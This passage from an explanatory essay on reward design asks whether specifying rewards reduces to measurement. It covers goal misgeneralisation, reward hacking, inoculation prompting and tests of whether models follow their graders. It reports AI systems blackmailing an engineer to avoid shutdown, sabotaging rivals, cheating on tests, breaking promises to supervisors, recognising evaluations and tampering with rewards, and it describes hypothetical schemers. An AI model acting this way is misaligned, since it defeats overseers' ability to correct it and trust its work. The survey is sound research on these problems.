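| 0 and 3 | 0.9 · e⁰ = 0.90 | 0.1 · e³ = 2.01 | 69% | 1.69 |

The second pair of rewards comes from subtracting 1 from each true value and multiplying the result by 3. Subtracting 1 from both has no effect, so the improvement comes entirely from multiplying by 3, which matters here because the penalty stays the same.

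The result depends on whether the penalty represents a real loss. An agent who buys a firm shouldn't get more than the full value of his output, because his effort is a real loss to him. In this example, the designer's score leaves the penalty out, so she wants the model to move further than training on the full value would take it. If the penalty represented a real loss, such as worse writing, she would have to subtract it from her score. Training on the true values would then score 1.16, and training on 0 and 3 would score 0.69. No reward could beat the true values, because the model would be maximising exactly what she wanted.

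Large enough rewards would make the model give the neutral reply almost every time. Wang, Lin and co-authors rule this out by keeping every reward between 0 and a limit B, which they compare to limited liability in a contract. They limit rewards because a model that moves too far from its base model may produce replies that score well but make little sense.

Within this limit, the best reward is a threshold. Every reply worth more than some cutoff gets B, and every reply worth less gets 0. To see why, write p for a reply's probability under the base model, v for its value and w for e^(reward/β), which the designer can set anywhere between 1 and e^(B/β). The user's average value is

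Σ p·w·v / Σ p·w.

This is a weighted average, so increasing the weight on a reply raises the average if the reply is worth more than the current average and lowers it if the reply is worth less. The designer should therefore give the highest possible weight to every reply worth more than the average value the model achieves in the end, and the lowest to every reply worth less.

Suppose, for example, that three replies are worth 0, 1.5 and 2, and that the base model gives them with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Let β be 1 and B be 2. The true values already use the whole range, so the designer can't scale them up, and training on them gives an average value of 1.30. Rewards of 0, 2 and 2 give 1.35. These rewards don't distinguish the second reply from the third, but raising the second reply's reward helps because that reply is worth more than the average and the base model gives it three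 times as often as the third. Rewarding only the third reply would give 1.18.

The researchers tested a smoothed version of the threshold, because a small error in a reply's estimated value can flip its reward from one extreme to the other under a sharp cutoff. They used it to steer existing models as they wrote replies, with a public reward model standing in for the user. In one test, the average score was 2.95 for the base model, 3.26 with the ordinary reward and 3.40 with the new one. The researchers had already tuned the strength of the ordinary reward, so scaling alone doesn't explain the gain. GPT-4 rated the new replies at least as good as those from the ordinary reward about two thirds of the time, but that includes ties, so it is weak evidence that people would prefer the new replies.

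This case weakens the measurement claim less than the bird case does. An exact measure would give senseless replies a low score, so the designer wouldn't need to limit rewards. She could scale up the true value until the penalty hardly mattered, and the model would give the best reply. The limit is largely a precaution against errors in the measure. Still, a penalty can be useful even with an exact reward. Pu and colleagues trained a model using tests of whether it had completed each task. When they removed a small penalty for moving away from the base model, its behaviour became less varied and it stopped improving, so its final score was 7 points lower.

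### Can the measurement claim be saved?

Those who think reward design reduces to measurement can point out that a designer may help a learner without changing which behavior is optimal. Potential-based terms do this by adding rewards for progress that cancel out over an episode. Sorg notes that for many learners, these terms have the same effect as better initial estimates of how promising each situation is. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) extends the guarantee of unchanged optimal behavior to some bonuses that can't take this form, and uses them for exploration in Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with very rare rewards.

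This works well for a learner that is only slow, but a limited learner may never reach the best policy, so preserving that policy isn't enough. Sorg proves that, for a system that plans a fixed number of steps ahead, adding a potential is equivalent to adding an estimate of the value of the last state it considers. If the system calculates everything before that state correctly, the right estimate makes up for the steps beyond it. But many planners sample only some of the possible futures, so they also make mistakes in the steps they do plan. Any potential adds the same total to two equally long routes between the same start and end, so it can't correct a mistake about just one of them. Other rewards can, and Sorg found that they gave better results in several environments, including the board game Othello.

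Even when potentials are enough, the designer has to know which situations are promising, and she may not know this even if she can measure the value of every result exactly.

**More training.** The bird that could plan eight moves ahead didn't need a special reward, and Sorg argues that an agent without limits never gains from one. Pu and colleagues make a similar case for language models. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 90 tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday applications, with 32 attempts per task in each round. The reward was 1 if an attempt passed every test and 0 otherwise. The share of test tasks the model completed rose from 23 to 80 percent.

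They then changed one thing at a time. With 8 attempts instead of 32, the result was 16.4 points lower, although this also reduced total practice. When they rewarded the model for the fraction of tests it passed, the result was 1.8 points lower. These are single runs, so the 1.8-point difference may be due to chance, but partial credit wasn't necessary once the model had enough attempts.

The same approach raised a 9-billion-parameter model's score from 31 to 48 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a version of the benchmark on which the 14-billion-parameter model had failed. The smaller model could already solve nearly a third of the problems, which suggests that the approach depends on how often a model succeeds at the start. Pu and colleagues also gave the model a reward of −0.2 instead of 0 when it produced nothing to test, so they didn't avoid reward design.

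Giving a reward costs the designer nothing, but each attempt uses compute. A designer can afford to go from 8 attempts to 32, but a task with one success in a billion attempts would need some other kind of help. That help can leave the true value as the reward throughout training. In *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026), for example, the model gets hints when all its unaided attempts fail. If an unaided attempt succeeds 1 percent of the time, 8 of them produce at least one success 8 percent of the time. If hints raise the success rate to 20 percent, 4 unaided attempts and 4 with hints produce at least one success 61 percent of the time. The claim therefore holds for many tasks, but only if the designer can pay for more training and better exploration.

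**Ability and incentives.** Contract theory takes the agent's possible actions and their consequences as given, and asks only how to make him choose the right one. An executive with perfect incentives can still buy a firm and ruin it through lack of skill, and the theorem doesn't promise otherwise. On this view, the true value also gives the bird perfect incentives, and its designer should give it the memory it lacks.

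This defence saves the theorem, but the claim about reward design is broader. A company can pay an executive for his results and separately teach him how to run the firm. In reinforcement learning, the reward is also part of the teaching, so it affects what the learner becomes able to do. The thirst penalty and the bonus for new actions are closer to teaching than to pay. A designer who can teach the learner in other ways, with hints, more practice or a larger network, can leave the reward equal to the true value.

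A designer who can't do that has to fit the reward to the learner's weaknesses and change it when the learner improves. The best reward for a learner with a lifetime of 25,000 steps penalized eating fish. If the designer kept that reward and doubled the lifetime, the learner would continue to eat worms.

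## Whether a trained policy pursues the reward it was trained on

The agent who buys a firm wants money, so the principal can steer him by changing the contract. The comparison with reinforcement learning depends on a policy pursuing reward in the same way. If it doesn't, a designer could correctly score everything the policy does and still end up with one that pursues something else.

### Reward as a training signal

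The AI researcher Alex Turner made this objection in 2022 in the essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. It starts from what common training methods do with the reward. After a policy takes action a in situation s, they change the network's parameters θ by

θ ← θ + α · G · ∇ log π(a | s),

where α is a small step size, G is the return that followed, and the last term is the change in the parameters that makes the action more likely. The return only sets how far the parameters move. The policy's input is the situation, so it doesn't even see the return.

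Turner imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led up to it, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. If the robot later works out what the button does, it could press the button itself, but training has strengthened its thoughts about rubbish rather than about the button. A robot that can foresee the results even has a reason not to press the button, since doing so would train it to press the button instead of collecting rubbish.

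Turner argues that selecting policies for high reward doesn't show that they pursue reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies it. If the robot's target is the only red object in the room, training favours reaching for red objects as much as it favours earning reward. Similarly, natural selection favoured leaving descendants, yet people use contraception. Turner concludes that designers should ask which habits of thought a given reward will strengthen, instead of looking for a reward that would be safe to maximise.

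### Why some researchers expect reward-seekers

Turner's essay covers only methods that adjust a policy directly, as in the formula above. Other learners pursue reward by construction, because they predict which actions will bring the most reward and then take them, like the simulated bird that planned its way to a worm. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong, reports that the writer gwern considers reward the target for a broad range of algorithms. But designers mostly train language models with the kind of methods Turner discusses, so the objection still has to be answered for those models.

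Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, give an answer that does apply to language models. Suppose a company trains a model on a thousand kinds of task, each with its own grader. Training strengthens a trick that works on one kind of task only when that task comes up, but it strengthens a habit of working out what the grader will check, and then doing it, on all thousand. That habit also works on new tasks. Language models learn general patterns in text instead of memorising it for much the same reason. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seeking is a simple goal, which doesn't require reasoning about how reward serves some further end.

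Turner has since conceded part of this. In 2022 he thought a system would form its main goals before it had any idea of reward. But a language model has read about rewards, graders and AI training before reinforcement learning begins, so it may already have thoughts about reward that training could strengthen. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did then, though he still expects that reinforcement learning won't produce it spontaneously.

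Mallen and Shlegeris don't claim that reward-seeking is bound to win. In their model, two other kinds of system can earn just as much reward:

- A schemer wants something else in the long run, and collects reward so that its developers will keep its goals intact and put it to use.
- A "kludge" has a patchwork of narrow motives, such as passing tests and pleasing the user, which together happen to add up to high reward.

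They expect a patchwork to do badly on unfamiliar tasks, but it could be enough if the developer uses only a few graders. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on episode or beyond episode*, another LessWrong essay, concludes that systems seeking reward within the current task are the most likely result, but says this is far from obvious.

The theorem requires only that the agent act as if he wanted money. After enough successful training, a policy acts as if it wanted reward in the situations it was trained on, whatever its motives, but its motives affect how it acts in other situations.

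### Games with the right reward

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations that a trained policy can pursue something other than the reward it was trained on. They used the video game CoinRun, in which a character runs and jumps past monsters to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else, so the reward was exactly what the designers wanted. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent usually ran past it to the end, avoiding the monsters as skilfully as before.

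They call this goal misgeneralisation: a policy earns little reward in new situations, yet what it does there still looks like the competent pursuit of some goal. They found it in other games too:

- An agent that had always found cheese in the upper right corner of a maze went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.
- An agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials.
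- An agent earned reward for opening chests, which required keys. In training keys were scarce. When there were plenty, it collected them all before it opened the remaining chests, although spare keys were worth nothing.

An agent can reach a goal without pursuing it, so its success rate can be misleading. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, an agent trained in the standard way got the coin in 59 percent of the levels where the coin could be anywhere. A simple baseline agent got it in 55.5 percent, because the coin is often on the way. The trained agent may have done better only because it was more skilled at avoiding monsters and lava.

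These agents were small networks playing simple games, and the remedy required little change to their training. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2 percent of the training levels, the agents became much more likely to pursue the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level could also find them everywhere else.

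### Two policies with the same reward

The reason for the failure isn't specific to games. Suppose a company trains a system to decide on refunds and gives it a reward of 1 for each correct decision and 0 for each wrong one. The company has the order records, so it scores every decision correctly. Of every 100 customers in the training data, 40 are owed a refund, and only those 40 attach a receipt. One policy decides by looking up the order, and another by checking for a receipt.

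Once the system is in use, 10 of the 40 have lost their receipts, and 15 of the 60 attach a receipt that is too old to count.

| | Looks up the order | Looks for a receipt |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward in training | 1 | 1 |
| Average value in use | 1 | 0.75 |
| Average reward in training if 2% of receipts mislead | 1 | 0.98 |

The expected return is the sum of η(s, a) · R(s, a), and η is zero for every policy in a situation that never comes up in training. Even if the designer wrote a perfect reward for handling a customer with a lost receipt, that reward doesn't affect the return if no such customer appears in training. With 20 such situations and two possible decisions in each, about a million policies tie for the highest return.

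When the reward doesn't distinguish between two goals, something else determines which one the policy pursues. Langosco and colleagues expect training to favour whatever is easier to learn or is rewarded more often, and a receipt on the screen is easier to learn than a rule about dates. The maze agent's reward did not favour yellow things over lines, so the agent's preference for yellow must have come from the network and the training method.

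The buyer of a firm gets the profit or bears the loss even when something happens that neither party foresaw, so he has a reason to deal with it well. But a policy that has stopped learning gets no reward after its release. *Two notions of a goal*, an essay that separates the measure of an agent's success from the states it tries to bring about, points out that such an agent goes on choosing actions after feedback has stopped shaping it.

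### Honest answers that taught cheating

A language model can also learn the wrong lesson when the situations it faces don't change. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems in which one test case was wrong, so a program could pass every test only by special-casing it. When an added instruction told the model to pass the tests even if it had to do this, it did so 28 percent of the time.

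The researchers generated ten answers per problem, kept only honest ones, and checked them with a second model and by hand, which left 146 examples. They then deleted the instruction that encouraged cheating and trained the model on the honest answers. On new problems from the same source, it cheated significantly more often than before. A copy trained on the same answers with the instruction left in place cheated less.

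The answers included the model's reasoning, which the filter ignored. The model mentioned the test cases in half of the examples, stated an intention to pass them in 32 percent, and noticed that one was wrong in 20 percent. In one example, it considered working around the incorrect results but then wrote the correct function. Training on such an example makes all of its text more likely, including the reasoning about working around the tests. Because the instruction had been deleted, the model learned to reason this way without it.

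Keeping only the honest answers is much like giving a reward of 1 for honesty and 0 for cheating, but the experiment used supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning. The effect also depended on how much the model cheated before training. GPT-4.1 cheated a lot, and the same examples made it cheat less, though still more than if the instruction had stayed in. Azarbal and her co-authors doubt that this effect explains why commercial models cheat. The result does show that correct scores for final answers don't guarantee that the model learns the intended behavior.

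### Instructions that change the lesson

Researchers have also used this effect in reverse. In inoculation prompting, the designer keeps the flawed training data, adds an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour, and removes the instruction after training. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in separate papers, both called *Inoculation Prompting*.

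Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model picks up both habits. When the training data began with an instruction to always speak Spanish, the model later answered in English, but still often in capitals. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training has less to change.

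The update formula supports this. If the model chooses a language with probability p, the push toward choosing it again is proportional to 1 − p. Suppose the model would write Spanish 1 percent of the time without the instruction and 95 percent of the time with it. The instruction then lowers 1 − p from 0.99 to 0.05, so the same example with the same score teaches Spanish about a twentieth as strongly.

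Wichers and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on programs that all cheated by hard-coding the answer to a test. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model wrote correct programs more often than before training. In most of their settings, instructions that strongly brought out the bad behaviour before training worked better, as the formula would predict. But small changes in wording could have a large effect. When they trained a model on data that taught it to agree with users, "behave as if" the user's solution is correct worked much better than "respond as if" it is.

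Under a contract, a worker's choice depends on his pay and his costs, so asking him to cheat wouldn't change what a given bonus makes him do. The designer of a learning system can also close the measurement gap by changing her instruction instead of the score. A reward for cheating is wrong if she asked for an honest program, but she can make it correct by asking for a dishonest one.

A designer can't always control where a trained behaviour appears. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, studied models that behave badly in general after training on one bad habit, such as writing insecure code. Inoculation prompting stopped this in ordinary tests, but the bad behaviour came back when a prompt resembled the training instruction, even if it had the opposite meaning. Mixing in good data had a similar weakness. GPT-4o trained on a mix with 20 percent insecure code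 gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 percent of ordinary questions, but to 22 percent when it had to format its answer as a Python program.

In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (September 2026), the training instructions used an invented word to mark a special environment. When the model was later told it was in "quarantine", a word it had come to link with the invented one, its misalignment score rose from 0.21 to 0.51 on questions like those in training and from 0.17 to 0.37 on other questions. *Shallow Beliefs* (September 2026) replaced the instruction with about 56,000 synthetic documents that described cheating on tests as compatible with being a good assistant. The model then learned to cheat through reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with wrong test cases, and it became misaligned more generally despite the documents.

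### Teaching the reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, gives the clearest comparison between kinds of correct training data. It addresses a failure in Claude 4 models, which in fictional dilemmas sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged a rival's research or framed someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did something like this in 22 percent of tests.

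The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well, but its rate of misbehavior fell only to 15 percent. They then generated new answers with extra instructions, such as to be open about uncertainty and to respect rules, and removed those instructions before training. The assistant behaved well in both sets of answers, but in the new ones it also explained its ethical reasons.

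| Training data | Amount (tokens) | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| Same, more data | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on dilemmas like those in the test nearly eliminated the bad behaviour in that test but didn't reduce misalignment in separate automated audits, so a company that relied on the test would have thought the problem solved. Training on advice data, in which a user has the dilemma and the assistant only gives an opinion, worked as well on the test with a twenty-eighth of the data, even though the advice data looks much less like the test. The model trained on it also did better on an older version of the audits.

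Reasons explain much of the difference. In a final step, Claude rewrote each answer in the advice to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should think and behave. Without that step, the rate of misaligned actions was 19 percent. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI systems, without scoring any actions, reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

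Kutasov and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning for most of these tests because it is faster. They report that reinforcement learning on the same prompts had similar effects when the rewards were right. They don't fully understand why some kinds of data work better than others.

### Testing whether a model follows its grader

In all these cases, the model learned something other than what it was scored on. A model could also learn to pursue the scores themselves. More varied training data would expose a refund system that looks for receipts, but not one that bases its decisions on what the grader would approve, because that system decides correctly whenever the grader is right.

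*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a way to tell whether a model follows its grader or its developers. Two copies of the model are trained on synthetic articles and papers that make opposite claims. One copy is taught that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other is taught the reverse. The first copy should be more honest if the model follows its developers, and the second should be if it follows the grader.

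They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning for capabilities, without safety training. In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but then can't finish its task without using it.

| Version of o3 | Breaks promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Breaks promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
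| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The pattern also appeared in harmless coding style choices, such as which loop to use. On average, the models followed the grader more as training went on, while their response to other authorities changed little. In a second model, gpt-oss-120b, training to cheat on tests raised the average gap in favour of the grader from 33 to 86 points.

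This is the best evidence so far for the view that training produces reward-seekers, but it has limits. The versions of o3 were unfinished, and the strength of the trend varied between tests. As a side effect, both sets of synthetic documents made the early version break far fewer promises, probably because they discussed honesty so much. Some models also recognise such tests and choose what they predict the testers want to see. And a model that responds to its grader's opinion need not be one that would abandon its task to get at the reward itself. Turner predicted that this second behaviour wouldn't arise spontaneously. In an Anthropic experiment that he cites, a model tampered with its reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

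A model that follows its grader is closer to the agent in the theorem, since it acts with its reward in mind. But that helps the designer only while she is grading. Højmark and colleagues point out in a summary, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, that even with a perfect grader, such a model could go wrong where nobody grades it. A worker whose bonus stops will probably take the easiest course, but a policy has no effort cost of its own, so its behavior is much harder to predict. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* makes the same point about cheating on tests. A system that cheats because it wants a high score may look for new ways to get one, whereas a system with a few narrow cheating habits probably won't.

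### What "measurement" has to include

Whether reward design reduces to a measurement problem depends on what the designer has to measure. If she only has to score correctly everything the policy does in training, the evidence refutes the claim that it does. The agents in CoinRun had an exact reward but learned to run to the right. GPT-4o-mini learned to cheat from training on only honest answers, and 10,000 examples of good behaviour barely changed Claude Sonnet 4. Only the games used reinforcement learning with a perfect reward, and they are small. But the refund example needs no experiment, because the tie between its two policies follows from the definition of the return.

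The narrow reading is still useful because a designer can act on it. She can check her scores against a better judge, as in the experiments with rubrics, and decide how much to spend on improving them. Mistakes in the scores also do damage that other kinds of training may not repair. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), reinforcement learning with tasks that rewarded cheating raised the cheating rate of the model gpt-oss-20b from 3 to 38 percent on impossible coding problems. Models first trained to have a good character still learned to cheat. Devoting about a quarter of each training step to questions about their constitution, with answers graded on how well they fit it, didn't help either. Kutasov and colleagues likewise don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

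On a broad reading of the claim that reward design reduces to measurement, the designer has to score every situation the policy could ever meet, and its reasons as well as its actions. The claim is then nearly true by definition, because a policy with the highest possible score would do the right thing everywhere for the right reasons, and any failure would count as something the score had missed. The exception is that a limited learner, such as the bird that needed a reward for exploring, may not find that policy. Azarbal et al. make a similar point in a footnote, writing that if "reward hacking" means exploiting a faulty reward, then it trivially comes from faulty rewards.

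Treating reward design as a measurement problem helps the designer decide what to check. The CoinRun scores left out levels with the coin elsewhere, which suggests testing unusual cases. The filter for honest programs left out the reasoning, which suggests reviewing that too. No score for actions can separate a model that follows its developers from one that follows its grader, but comparing copies of the model with different beliefs might.

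But the designer can't turn all of these checks into rewards. Comparing copies gives one result for a whole model, so it can't score a single answer. She could score the written reasoning, but a model may then learn to write more acceptable reasons and keep acting on the old ones.

The broad reading also doesn't help her choose among examples that are all scored correctly. Both of Anthropic's larger data sets showed the right behaviour in dilemmas like the test, and 3 million tokens of advice to users worked as well as 85 million tokens of those dilemmas. To predict that result, she would need a theory of how models generalise from their training.
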